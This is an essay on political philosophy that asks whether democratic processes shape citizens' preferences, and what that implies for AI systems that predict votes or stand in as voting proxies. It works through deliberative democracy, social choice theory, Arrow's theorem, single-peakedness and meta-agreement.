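# How democratic processes shape what people want, and what this means for human control of AI-assisted government

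## The question and the terms it needs

A democratic government should do at least roughly what its citizens want. Political theorists have long disagreed about where those wants come from. In one tradition, people already hold preferences about taxes, schools or immigration, and elections collect and count them. A rival tradition holds that people form some of their preferences by campaigning, arguing, voting and living under the resulting laws. In *The constitution of deliberative democracy*, Nino asks whether democracy is valuable because it can change people's preferences or because it leaves them alone.

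That question stayed mostly academic while the only way to learn what millions of people wanted on a particular bill was to ask them, or a sample of them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now use some of a person's earlier answers to estimate how that person would rate a policy statement they haven't seen. A government could, in principle, act on such estimates without asking people about the bill.

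### A predictor that is always right

Suppose a government has a system that correctly predicts how each citizen would vote on every proposed law. The government stops holding votes and enacts whatever a majority would have chosen. What, if anything, have the citizens lost?

They have gained from the system in two ways. It counts everybody, whereas turnout in elections is often lower among poorer people (Schneier and Sanders, 2025, *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*). It can also settle hundreds of questions a year, while a ballot paper has room for only a few. Anyone who thinks a vote is only a way of finding out what people want will see little to weigh against these gains.

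Isaac Asimov described a version of the case in his 1955 short story "Franchise". In the story, set in November 2008, a computer called Multivac uses most of the available information about the economy and politics to estimate who will win the election. It can't measure some social influences, as the economist Tyler Cowen recounts in Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013), so it picks one "representative" citizen and asks him about the country's mood, with questions such as what he thinks of the price of eggs. His answers, combined with the computer's data, settle the election. The citizen, Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana, dreads the job because he expects people to blame him for the result. By the end of the day he is proud that Americans have exercised their franchise through him, although nobody has voted.

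*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) traces the story to two real forecasts. The pollster George Gallup predicted Roosevelt's victory in 1936, and the UNIVAC I computer predicted Eisenhower's landslide in 1952. People still voted in both years, so anyone could compare the forecast with the count. A system that replaces the election, as Multivac does, leaves no count to check its predictions against, so citizens would have to take "always right" on trust.

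Even if the predictor is accurate, a harder problem remains. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman examines a more realistic version of Multivac, which the writer Jamie Susskind calls "data democracy". This system works out what citizens want from their travel, purchases, searches and social media activity. Lechterman objects that impulse buying and doom-scrolling are poor evidence of what people want on reflection, and that some of what people do want is hateful or confused. The objection about evidence does not apply to the perfect predictor, which is right about votes and does not have to guess from clicks. Lechterman's more basic objection is that people fully develop their preferences only by exchanging reasons in public. He writes that data democracy assumes preferences are exogenous to political participation, meaning that people would want the same things whether or not they took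 part.

If that assumption is false, "how would this citizen vote?" has more than one correct answer. The system might correctly predict how she would vote this afternoon, with what she knows now, or how she would vote after a month of campaigning that will now never happen. A government that acts on the first prediction enacts something the campaign might have talked her out of, while one that acts on the second imposes a law she does not currently want, on the ground that she would have come to want it. Revel and Pénigaud note a similar gap in deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a random sample of people, brief them, bring them together to discuss, and survey them again. The second survey shows what a better-informed public would think, but the actual public did not take part in the discussion and may think something else.

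### Preferences, and what a group does with them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person prefers X to Y. This is a judgement about options, and it may not match the person's behaviour. A smoker who buys a packet every morning may still prefer a country with a tobacco ban to one without.

The phrase "social preferences" has two meanings. Economists use it for one person's concern with how others fare, such as altruism or a taste for fairness. In the debate about democracy, it means what the members of a society want for that society, together with the collective ranking derived from those wants. A voter who wants a tax cut purely for his own benefit has a social preference in the political sense but not in the economists' sense.

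Aggregation is the use of a rule to turn individual wants into a collective ranking. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three options. Four voters rank the options a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. If the option with the most first places wins, a wins with four of seven. The Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last, so b beats a by nine points to eight. Even a machine with a perfect record of all seven rankings could not determine which option the group wants until somebody chose the rule.

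Preference formation is the process by which people come to want one policy more than another. It can happen through schooling, news, advertising, family arguments and possibly politics itself. Preferences are endogenous when the institution that is supposed to serve them also affects them. Data democracy assumes that preferences are exogenous, meaning that the institution does not affect them. Preferences can form through deliberation, which is informed, balanced and civil discussion of a decision by the people subject to it. Most political talk falls short of that standard, so evidence about deliberation may not apply to an ordinary election campaign.

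### Delegates, mediators and control

AI can play different roles in collective decisions. An AI delegate speaks, ranks or votes in place of a particular person. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed that each citizen train a personal bot, which would negotiate with other citizens' bots to design and approve legislation. The perfect predictor is in effect a delegate for everybody at once. An AI mediator summarises, moderates or drafts for people who take part themselves, so they still hear one another's views, even if only in condensed form, and make up their own minds.

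Either kind of system can be advisory, like an opinion poll, if its output informs a decision that people then make. It can also be binding, like an election, if its output is the decision. Revel and Pénigaud want AI-generated pictures of public opinion to serve as compasses that help a public see where it might go, and they oppose making them binding.

Human control over AI often means that an official checks a machine's output and approves it. Democratic control requires more, because the people affected must have a standing ability to form, contest and reverse collective decisions. An official could sign the laws that the perfect predictor recommends, and occasionally refuse one, even if citizens had no such ability.

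### The argument, step by step

With these terms the case against the predictor runs as follows.

1. What people want from politics depends partly on the process by which they decide: what they learn, whom they hear, which options they see, how they vote.
2. So, before that process has run, there is no complete set of preferences for a machine to read.
3. So a government that replaces the process with a reading changes, or removes, the thing it meant to serve.
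4. So how people reach a decision matters alongside what they decide.
5. So human control has to cover how preferences form, and cannot stop at the final decision.

None of these inferences is automatic. An outcome can depend on a process and still be predictable, so a defender of the predictor can propose that the machine simulate the whole campaign and report where opinion would end up. The reply is that a simulated campaign changes only simulated citizens, while the real ones keep their old opinions and live under a law whose reasons they never heard. The word "complete" also matters. On questions that people have argued over for decades, a machine may be able to find nearly all of what they want. On a new and technical bill, there may be almost no existing opinion to find, and the answers a pollster gets will depend a good deal on the wording.

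Another reason to think that replacement changes what it measures is that people react to predictions about themselves, so a system that governs by predicting their opinions also influences those opinions. Schneier and Sanders, who are broadly hopeful about AI in politics, worry that citizens who come to believe an AI's version of their preferences could lose any sense of personal conviction, and that the resulting feedback could push them towards extreme views.

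Committed opponents disagree at the fourth step. Democracy can be judged instrumentally, by its results compared with those of other methods, or intrinsically, by values inherent in the method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. An instrumentalist can accept every earlier step and still care about debate only because it tends to produce better laws. Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", a machine that rules by its own judgement of justice and does so better than people could. He argues that a consistent instrumentalist would have a moral obligation to hand over power to it.

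He is also unsure whether the usual non-instrumental reply holds up. Many philosophers value democracy because it gives nobody a higher rank than anybody else, but a ruling machine would not be one person ranked above the others, so its rule might not violate equality in that way. He thinks people would still have an interest in living in a world they can recognise as their own making, but he leaves open how much that interest weighs against a large reduction in injustice.

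If news, discussion and the choice of options help to shape preferences, whoever runs those channels influences a decision before anyone votes on it, and a right to veto the result does not remove that influence. But extending human control to how preferences form is also risky, because a state that claims to protect the formation of opinion can use that claim to justify managing it. The definition of human control therefore places the power with the people affected, not with a guardian acting for them.

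### Three readings of "shaped"

People who say that democratic processes shape what a society wants may mean any of three things, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

On the causal reading, taking part changes individual preferences. This is an empirical claim that researchers can test by comparing people who took part with similar people who did not, before and after. Relevant evidence comes from deliberation experiments, experiments in which some groups vote on their rules while others have the same rules imposed, opinion surveys before and after a referendum or a new law, and trials of persuasion by AI. A measured change does not show that the new opinion is better, because participants may have learned something or may have followed the most confident speaker.

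On the constitutive reading, a group has no collective will until some process produces one. Ingham (2013) shows why this is separate from claims about individuals' preferences. The economist Joseph Schumpeter attacked the idea of a popular will by arguing that individual citizens' political opinions are indeterminate and incoherent. The political scientist William Riker's later attack applies even if every citizen has fully formed and rational opinions, because the trouble arises in combining them, as Condorcet's and Arrow's results on voting rules show. So individuals with perfectly stable preferences might have no determinate collective will, while individuals who change their minds weekly might still have a clear collective ranking each week.

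The main tools here are philosophical argument and formal models. A survey cannot settle the question, because anyone who reports "what the public wants" has already chosen a rule for combining the answers. Surveys can show how often real opinions fall into patterns where different rules give different results.

On the procedural reading, people value the process itself and would miss it even if it never changed anyone's mind. Researchers can ask people about this in surveys, or run experiments that hold an outcome fixed, vary how the group reached it, and measure whether some procedures make people less likely to accept the outcome or comply with it. This reading creates an unexpected problem for the perfect predictor. If most citizens would vote to keep voting, the predictor will predict that, and a government bound by its predictions must reinstate elections. The problem disappears if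 citizens do not care how decisions are made, although a philosopher could still argue that they ought to care.

### A current dispute

An exchange in late 2025 raised all of these issues. In their book *Rewiring Democracy*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe democracy as an information system that turns individual preferences into group decisions and carries them out. They also consider AI proxies that would vote for people. In her *Nature* review of the book, *AI Has a Democracy Problem* (2025), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks shares many of its aims, including publicly controlled alternatives to commercial AI, but thinks its premise undermines them.

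She argues that governing shapes preferences as well as counting them, and that street-level officials remake policy as they carry it out. She also denies that better information would end political conflict, because some interests cannot be measured on a common scale, and she warns that statistical models work worst for people far from the average. She thinks the proxies that vote without consulting anyone put outputs ahead of the messy processes that form opinions and bind communities together. As evidence that people can change, she cites shifts in norms on race, gender, smoking and seat belts.

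The examples show that attitudes change, sometimes quickly, but they don't show that democratic politics caused the change, which she needs for her argument. Medical research, advertising, prices and fines also influenced how people came to regard cigarettes.

Schneier and Sanders do not quite hold the view that Eubanks attacks. They write that education, discussion and debate create preferences, which do not appear in people's heads ready for an AI to discern. "The act of doing democracy makes democracy work," they say, and their most basic worry about proxies is that people will lose the ability to do it. Diab's 2026 review of *Rewiring Democracy*, which shares the book's title, is milder than Eubanks but reaches a similar diagnosis. He finds it useful to picture democracy as an information system when considering how AI might improve or impede particular institutions, but says this picture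 leaves out productive disagreement, compromise and the meeting of citizens as equals. If so, slow public argument can be a sign of a healthy democracy.

The two sides still disagree about whether a proxy may act without asking the person it represents. Schneier and Sanders would allow this when her past behaviour clearly indicates her position, and would otherwise have the proxy check with her. Eubanks objects to the proxy acting without asking. Her objection is strongest if people often reconsider when asked, including people whose first answer was predictable.

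## Arguments that the public will is formed in discussion and voting

Eubanks's objection to voting proxies is part of a dispute about how preferences form, which economists and philosophers were having decades before anyone could build such a proxy. Those who think the public will is formed in discussion and voting start from different premises, and several would reject one another's conclusions.

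### Buchanan's reply to Arrow

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow took each person's ranking of the options as fixed. He proved that no voting rule that meets a few modest conditions can always combine these rankings into a consistent collective ranking.

Frank Knight, an economist at the University of Chicago, had long objected to treating wants as fixed. In *The Ethics of Competition* (1923) he argued that an economic system largely creates the wants it satisfies, so satisfying them is weak evidence that the system is good. He described democracy as "government by discussion", meaning a shared search for answers that people could accept on their merits, and he thought one-sided persuasion was closer to force than to discussion.

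James Buchanan argued against Arrow in a 1954 article, *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*. If democracy is government by discussion, he wrote, people must be able to change their values while deciding. If they arrived with a fixed ranking of every option, they would have no reason to discuss. So a theory that holds these rankings fixed leaves out what makes a government democratic.

The middle step is too strong. Two people who both want fewer road deaths can have a useful argument about speed cameras without changing what they value, because they disagree about what cameras do. Landwehr, in *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*, thinks deliberative theorists tend to treat all preferences as if they were factual beliefs like these, and so overlook stable interests. A landlord and a tenant may agree on every fact about rent control and still want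 different laws.

Buchanan also rejected Arrow's requirement that a group's choices be consistent, because he thought it treated a society as if it were a person. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) contrasts this "organismic" conception of collective choice with his individualist one, and quotes a 1949 paper in which he called terms like "social utility" vague and of little use in discussing policy. He saw a benefit in inconsistency, because shifting majorities let a country try a policy, drop it and try a compromise, while a permanent majority could keep defeating the same minority.

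Buchanan defends the causal reading and is dismissive of the idea of a collective will. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017), a post on an economics blog, quotes his remark that voting and the market rest on a philosophy that "presumes no social utility". DBx credits Arrow, among others, with proving that there is no will of the people to discover, and concludes that democracy exists to give each person a say. Buchanan himself objected that nobody should have expected a society to have a consistent ranking.

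### How a majority comes to be one

The philosopher John Dewey thought discussion could form a majority as well as change individuals. *The Public and Its Problems* (Dewey, 1927) was a reply to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who doubted that the public was able to govern. Dewey agreed with Lippmann that the public was confused and easy to manipulate, and with critics of majority rule that, as a bare rule, it is foolish. But he pointed out that before a majority forms, people debate and change their proposals to meet the objections of minorities, and the losers know that they may win next time. He thought voting matters mostly because it forces people to discuss and persuade beforehand. A government that already has an accurate forecast of how people would vote does not have to go out and ask for their votes, as a politician who needs them does.

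Dewey defines a public as everyone affected indirectly by other people's dealings, and seriously enough that somebody should look after the effects. These people may not know that they have anything in common. Families downstream of a factory may share an illness before any of them knows that the water is causing it, and they can come to want something together only by talking to each other. On his view, there is no public to have a will until these people communicate. He did not think the public of the 1920s had managed this, and he concluded that the conditions of debate needed improving.

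In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) argues that democracy is valuable in three ways. He holds that political participation is good in itself, which is the procedural reading. He also holds that it makes governments listen, and argues that this is why no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Finally, he gives democracy a "constructive" role, in which citizens learn from one another and so form their values and priorities. This is the causal reading, and Sen extends it to people's idea of what they need. People would like to be immortal, but they don't call immortality a need, because they know that nobody can supply it. Their idea of a need depends on which deprivations they think a society could prevent, and they learn that partly through discussion.

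Sen's main example is the Indian state of Kerala, where the fertility rate had fallen without coercion to 1.7 children per woman, below China's 1.9. Sen attributes much of the fall to public discussion of how large families affect young women's lives, and says that high literacy, especially among women, made this discussion possible. But schooling can also reduce family size in other ways, and he offers no way to separate those effects from the effect of discussion. The example also doesn't isolate the effect of democracy, since India's less literate states had elections too, so it is at most evidence for the effect of widespread and well-informed discussion.

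### Citizens and consumers

The political theorist Jon Elster made the best-known case against treating politics as a kind of shopping. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) starts from the assumption in social choice theory that the options and people's preferences are given. He objects that people may misreport their preferences, because under most voting rules they can sometimes get a better result by lying. He adds that what people sincerely want may depend on what they think they can get.

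His central argument concerns the difference between a consumer and a citizen. We let consumers choose as they please insofar as their choices affect only themselves. A citizen's choices affect other people, who can fairly object if those choices rest on spite or on preferences formed in the wrong way. So the principle that the customer is always right does not carry over to politics, which has to achieve justice as well as efficiency.

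A possible remedy is public argument, which Elster associates with the early views of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, though he admits his version of them is stylised. The remedy has two premises. The first is that nobody in a public debate can say "choose this because it's good for me", so everyone must at least pretend to care about the common good. The second is that people who keep up the pretence will eventually come to mean it.

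Elster sympathises with this view but criticises it at length. He points out that people who come to believe what they say only to escape the discomfort of hypocrisy have hardly reasoned their way to their beliefs. People may also mistake their own interest for the common good, by adopting whichever economic theory implies that only the policy that pays them will work. Some will go along with the majority, so he would trust a decision more if a minority had voted against it. Time for discussion is also limited, so people must eventually vote. He concludes that discussion can supplement aggregation but never replace it.

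Elster accepts the causal reading with heavy qualifications. He rejects the view that politics is an end in itself. The Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in nineteenth-century Britain, gained self-respect from their struggle, but only because they were seriously trying to win the vote. Such benefits are by-products of participation, and they disappear when people pursue them directly. If he is right, a government could not preserve the educational value of public debate while letting a machine make the decisions, because participants would know that the debate could not affect the outcome. His argument does not apply to people who value an equal say because they think they are owed one, whether or not it benefits them.

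In *Preferences and Politics* (1991), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people's preferences depend partly on existing law. For instance, people often value a thing more once the law has made it theirs. A government therefore cannot stay neutral by deferring to preferences, because its own earlier decisions helped to shape them. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, a reply to a related essay by Sunstein, describes his target as "subjective welfarism", the view that private preferences should be the sole basis of government decisions.

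Sunstein listed cases in which a democracy may override private choices. Citizens may vote for better broadcasting than they choose to watch, or for protecting wilderness they'll never visit. Unjust conditions may have led them to lower their hopes. Or, like smokers, they may have habits that defeat their own longer-term wishes. He too relies on the causal reading, but he uses it to justify government intervention, so he faces the charge of paternalism more directly than the others. He has a good answer in the broadcasting case, since the citizens themselves voted to be overruled, but that answer doesn't apply when officials decide that somebody's hopes are too low.

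### Legitimacy without a prior will

In his 1987 article *On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation*, the French political theorist Bernard Manin argued, roughly, that a law can bind people who voted against it because people do not start with fully formed preferences.

1. Rousseau and many later theorists based the authority of law on a will that people already have when they come to decide.
2. People do not arrive with a complete and consistent set of wants. They learn from others what they had overlooked, including conflicts among their own aims.
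3. So a will that exists beforehand cannot be the source of a law's authority.
4. So the source is the process in which people form their wills, provided that everyone may take part.

The last step does not follow from the others, because a law's authority might come from its results, or the law might have no authority. Anyone who defends the step has to explain what is good about the process.

According to Niesen (2025), in *La délibération politique*, a review of Manin's collected essays, Manin's views changed over the years. In 1987 he thought a majority vote showed which side had the stronger arguments, but by "stronger" he meant only that they had won over more people, so a clever lie could count as a strong argument. He later stopped thinking that deliberation itself requires majority rule, and put more weight on the respect a majority shows the other camp by having to listen to it.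 He also came to admire the assemblies of ancient Athens, where speakers attacked each other's proposals and the audience listened, weighed the arguments and voted. Niesen stresses that on this account deliberation gives individuals the materials to convince themselves and does not merge them into a collective will. Manin therefore combines the causal reading with a procedural conclusion about legitimacy.

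Joshua Cohen, an American philosopher, comes closer to the constitutive reading. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), he holds that outcomes are legitimate if and only if equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on them. In his view, the common good consists of the interests that survive deliberation. Participants look for consensus and vote if they don't find it.

Cohen's definition makes legitimacy depend on what free and equal people could agree to, so a defender of the perfect predictor can argue that a good enough simulation might work this out without assembling anybody. Cohen clearly wants real discussions, since he asks institutions to mirror the ideal discussion as far as possible. But his definition alone does not explain why they are needed. The reason must be either that nobody could trust the simulation or that people are entitled to take part.

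Habermas built this need for real participants into his mature theory. *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) describes democratic politics as running on two tracks. Informal opinion-formation happens in newspapers, associations, protests and everyday conversation. None of these can decide anything, so people are free to notice new problems and find words for them. Formal will-formation happens in parliaments, which follow set procedures and make binding decisions. Elections and public pressure carry opinions from the informal track to the formal one, and officials may use only the power that the resulting laws give them.

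On his reading, public argument constitutes the people's will, and their sovereignty lies in the whole circulation of argument rather than in any single body or person. By this stage he also accepted compromise and majority voting, so the objection that people never reach unanimity has less force against him than against the earlier version. In *Democratic ownership and deliberative participation*, McBride gives the participants a more active part, arguing that citizens who "own" their democracy must think of themselves as sharing in a collective agency. On either view, a machine that turned opinion data directly into law would cut out the formal track, where people have to put a proposal into words, amend it and answer for it.

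### What the opponents dispute

Schumpeter accepted that politics forms the popular will, which he called "the product and not the motive power" of politics, in a phrase that Elster quotes. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) he compared this process to advertising and called the result a manufactured will. He thought advertising has a limit, because a smoker eventually finds out whether the cigarettes are any good. A voter cannot try out a foreign policy, and since one vote almost never decides an election, she has little reason to study the subject. Schumpeter concluded that democracy is a method by which politicians compete for power, and that voters do little more than choose the winners. He and Dewey agree that politics forms opinion, but disagree about whether people can make it form opinion well.

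In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that elections cannot reveal a popular will and that their use is to let people vote officials out. Different voting rules can pick different winners, and a person who controls the order of votes can sometimes control the result. Because voters may vote tactically, nobody can reliably infer from the result what they wanted. Discussion helps only if it changes opinions enough for different rules to pick the same winner, for example by getting people to see an issue as a choice between more and less of one thing.

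A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that a people may have a will only after it has used its procedure, just as a knockout tournament produces a real champion even though a league might have had a different winner. The reply is sound, but if another fair procedure would have produced the opposite will, the winners can claim only that they won fairly, not that they discovered what the people really wanted.

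The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Susan Stokes wrote sceptical chapters for *Deliberative Democracy* (1998), edited by Elster. Przeworski observes that most political argument is about causes, such as whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. Someone who comes to believe that it does will oppose the increase without any change in her basic values. Ordinary citizens can rarely check such claims, and they hear the well-funded ones most often. Some claims also go untested because people believe them. If everyone expects a tax to drive investors away, nobody passes it, and so nobody finds out whether it would.

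Stokes defines deliberation as a change in preferences that results from communication, so a lobby's advertising campaign counts as deliberation when it changes preferences. She adds that a campaign may convince politicians that the public holds an opinion it barely has. Deliberative theorists can answer that neither case meets their standard of equal and reasoned discussion. This answer preserves their ideal but abandons the claim that public discussion as it now happens forms a will worth obeying. Stokes's account strengthens the causal reading, because it also describes politics shaping preferences.

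Instrumentalists deny that democracy gains any authority from its power to change people's minds. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), the philosopher Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of power over other people. He holds that political power must be justified to those who live under it, and that it is justified when it protects their fundamental rights better than any alternative would. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), compares democracy to a hammer, which we should replace if we find a better tool. He thinks political participation tends to make people more partisan and less reasonable.

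Brennan has since defended a method called enlightened preference voting. Citizens would state their political preferences, give their demographic details and take a test of basic political knowledge. Statisticians would then predict what the same population would want if everyone had scored full marks, and the government would act on that prediction. Defenders of the causal reading can object that the method accounts only for the information people gain from discussion. Experiments can test whether people gain much else from it.

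### When a process makes its own supporters

Theorists who defend the democratic formation of the public will also have a problem. They might point out that citizens approve of the laws and of the way they make them.

1. If people approve of a process, that is a reason to think it good.
2. A process that shapes preferences also helps to produce the approval.
3. A propaganda ministry can produce approval of itself too.
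4. The approval it produces gives us no reason to think it good.
5. So approval that a process has produced cannot by itself vindicate the process.

People sometimes cut down their wants to fit what they can get, forming what are called adaptive preferences, even when no ministry is trying to change what they want. In the fable, the fox cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster points out that a planner cannot justify giving the grapes to another animal by saying that the fox does not want them, since the fox thinks they are sour only because he expects to go without.

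People who have never had a say over their city's budget might tell a pollster that budgets are best left to officials. They may have thought about it and be right, or they may have stopped wanting what nobody offered, and their answer would be the same either way. Elster says that what matters is how a preference came about. He admits that he cannot define the right way and can only list some wrong ones, such as adapting to what is possible or to what other people do. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) suggests a practical check, which is to make the option available and see whether the preference changes. Resignation tends to vanish once people have the option, while a dislike based on experience tends to last. A system that only predicts opinions cannot run this check, so even a completely accurate prediction would not show whether people were resigned to having no say.

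Sen's case for democracy is nearly circular. He notes that people now presume that a nation without democracy would approve of it after living under it. But people can grow used to many systems and approve of them for that reason. He has better evidence in India's election after the "emergency" of the mid-1970s, when a government that had suspended basic rights went to the voters largely on that issue and lost. Voters had a chance to approve of the system that had been shaping them, and they rejected it. However, Indians had lived under democracy for decades before the emergency, so their attachment to civil rights had also formed under a political system.

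Habermas and Cohen answer the circularity problem by counting approval when people reach it under fair conditions, in a discussion that is open to anyone and free of threats, and in which every side has to give reasons. This breaks part of the circle, because an observer can check, without first deciding which opinion is correct, who had access, who paid and whether opponents could reply. A propaganda ministry would fail this check however popular it was. Manin's adversarial version is easier to apply, because it needs only organised opposition or, where there is none, a devil's advocate.

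But fair conditions matter only if people are equals whose objections deserve an answer, and no discussion can prove this to someone who denies it. The justification therefore rests on a moral premise, and approval is supporting evidence. Elster also raises a practical difficulty, using the theorem of the second best from economics. Meeting more of the conditions for an ideal outcome does not necessarily bring that outcome closer. A debate that is fair in most respects may be worse than no debate, for example if it persuades some people to act for the common good and leaves the rest free to exploit them.

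Buchanan and Dewey instead ask whether a decision stays open to revision. If a law's opponents can campaign, win and repeal it, then approval of the law has survived repeated chances to withdraw it. Approval produced by a propaganda ministry doesn't face that test. The test is weakest where people have most adapted their preferences to what they can get, because they won't bother to reopen a question at the next election if they're sure they don't want the alternative. It also fails people who are not there to vote, such as future generations. Elster notes that counting present preferences might stop neighbours dumping rubbish in one another's gardens, but not in the gardens of the next generation.

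A further reply places some rights, such as free speech, association and the vote, beyond the reach of any majority, so that no process can take away people's means of objecting to it. But someone still has to decide what the rights are. If a vote decides, the reasoning is circular again, and if a court decides, the people affected lose some of their control. Elster worries that rules meant to protect people from their own bad decisions can become prisons. Habermas argues that the rights are not an outside limit, because people who want to make law together by discussion must already have granted them to one another. His argument works well for speech, assembly and the vote, but less well for property, since people can debate and vote without owning much.

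Instrumentalists can avoid the circle by giving up approval as the standard. Arneson judges results by whether people's rights are fulfilled, which doesn't depend on what anyone has come to like. Judging laws by how well they satisfied people's wants would bring the circle back, because the laws would have shaped those wants. But instrumentalists still need a standard of good results, and citizens disagree about that too. In Brennan's scheme, somebody must write the test of political knowledge, and the choice of questions could bias the estimate. He suggests that citizens could settle such things democratically, but then the process would again start with their discussion and voting.

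## Formal models of collective choice when preferences change

Buchanan complained that Arrow's theory held people's rankings fixed and so left them nothing to discuss. Later theorists kept Arrow's mathematics but let people change their rankings before the vote. Their models show which changes of mind would help a group decide consistently, and how much power people gain if they can steer those changes.

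### Condorcet's paradox and Arrow's theorem

Suppose 99 residents of a town must choose between three plans for an empty site: flats (x), a school (y) and a park (z). Thirty-three rank the plans x>y>z, 33 rank them y>z>x, and 33 rank them z>x>y. In head-to-head votes, flats beat the school by 66 to 33, and the school beats the park and the park beats flats by the same margin. Whichever plan the town adopts, 66 residents prefer the same alternative. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each resident's ranking is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

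Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, states the theorem as five conditions, which no rule for ranking three or more options can meet together:

1. Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. Collective rationality: the rule always produces a consistent ranking, without circles.
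3. The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x against y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.
5. Non-dictatorship: no one person's ranking always becomes the group's.

Some familiar voting rules violate independence. In Revel and Pénigaud's seven-voter example, b beats a by nine points to eight under the Borda count. If the two voters who rank the options b, c, a moved a above c, a would gain two points and win, although no voter had changed their ranking of a relative to b. A rule like this gives people a reason to misreport what they think of c.

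Condorcet's paradox and Arrow's theorem both take preferences as given. If a society's discussions reliably prevented the combinations of preferences that produce majority cycles, it could drop Arrow's universal domain condition, which requires a voting rule to handle every possible combination. A rule could then meet the other four conditions.

### Preferences that fit on a line

The economist Duncan Black identified a pattern of preferences that prevents majority voting from going in circles. When options are arranged along a line, a person's ranking fits the line if she likes them less and less as she moves away from her favourite in either direction. A group's preferences are single-peaked if everyone's ranking fits the same line. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, point out that a single person's preferences are trivially single-peaked, since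 her ranking fits a line that lists the options from her most to least favourite.

With three options on the line x-y-z, four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked: x>y>z, y>x>z, y>z>x and z>y>x. The other two put the middle option last. So a group's preferences over three options are single-peaked when there is at least one option that nobody ranks last. In the town, each plan comes last for 33 people, so the town's preferences are not single-peaked.

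Black showed that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the favourite of the median voter, when voters are ordered by their favourites, beats every rival. The median voter prefers her own favourite to any rival on its left. So does everyone whose favourite lies further right, because the median voter's favourite lies between theirs and the rival. Together they are more than half of the voters. The same argument works for rivals on the right.

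Voters also have no reason to lie under this rule. Someone whose favourite is to the left of the winner can change the result only by pretending to want something to the right of it, which would move the winner further from what she wants.

Real groups rarely fit a line perfectly, so researchers measure proximity to single-peakedness, the largest share of the group whose rankings all fit one line. In the town it is 66 out of 99, or two thirds. This is the lowest possible score for three options, because at least one option must be ranked last by no more than a third of voters. A score of 70% with three options is therefore close to the minimum. Even a high score does not mean that voters understand the choice in the same way, since two voters can fit the same line for unrelated reasons.

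List thinks that circles are less of a threat than textbooks suggest. Theorists often estimate how common circles are by assuming that every ranking is equally likely, the assumption that makes circles most probable. In a large electorate, even slight tilts towards some rankings can push the probability of a circle towards zero. Studies of real votes also suggest that circles are rare. This weakens Riker's case against a popular will where it relies on circles, but not his point that different rules can pick different winners.

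### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Discussion might bring people closer to arranging the options along the same line without making them want the same thing. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List 2002) distinguishes substantive agreement, in which people rank the options alike, from meta-level agreement, in which they see the choice in the same terms. Two councillors might disagree about a new road and still agree that the question is how much clean air to give up for growth.

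Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, used this idea to reconcile two schools that many people thought were at odds. Social choice theorists had proved the impossibility results, while deliberative democrats had put their hopes in public reasoning. Dryzek and List argued that deliberation can create the conditions in which voting gives meaningful results, so the impossibility theorems are a reason for democracy to include deliberation. List later broke the mechanism into steps:

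1. Discussion leads people to see the choice in terms of one issue, such as the economy against the environment.
2. They agree on where each option lies along that issue.
3. Each person settles on a favourite position and likes options less the further they lie from it.

In deliberative polls, participants' preferences have tended to move in this direction.

Jonathan Aldred replied in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2004). He agreed that much of the supposed conflict was illusory, because people had blamed social choice theory for claims that belong to rational choice theory, the study of how rational individuals behave. But he questioned how Dryzek and List had used universal domain and independence. By List's account, he also objected that single-peakedness is very demanding and that many issues do not reduce to one line. In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy: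 a response to Aldred*, Dryzek and List accepted that they had been ambiguous about independence, but objected to his description of the reconciliation, which they thought gave deliberative democrats a bad excuse to ignore social choice theory.

List responds to the worry that options may not fit on one line by pointing out that weaker patterns also keep majority preferences from going in circles. Sen showed in 1966 that it is enough if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks last. But while theorists have a plausible account of how discussion could put options on a line, they have no comparable account of how it could produce Sen's condition.

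Ottonelli and Porello go further than Aldred, arguing that meta-agreement might be even harder to reach than agreement on the options themselves, and that it leaves little room for pluralism. One of their examples concerns religious schools. A voter who is thinking about how widely religious education will be available prefers banning these schools to allowing private ones, and private ones to publicly funded ones. Suppose another voter cares mainly about state oversight. She likes the ban best, can live with publicly funded religious schools because inspectors visit them, and likes private ones least. Her ranking is sensible, but it does not fit a line that orders the options by availability, because her least preferred option lies in the middle. She can join the meta-agreement and keep her first choice, but only if she stops letting oversight affect how she ranks the other two options.

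List has also proved a limit on how discussion can change minds. He requires the process to accept any starting rankings, leave everyone with a consistent ranking, preserve unanimity where it already exists and not make people ignore their own starting views entirely. He also requires a version of independence, under which people's final view of x against y depends only on the group's starting views of x against y. With three or more options, the only process that meets all these conditions is one in which nobody changes their mind.

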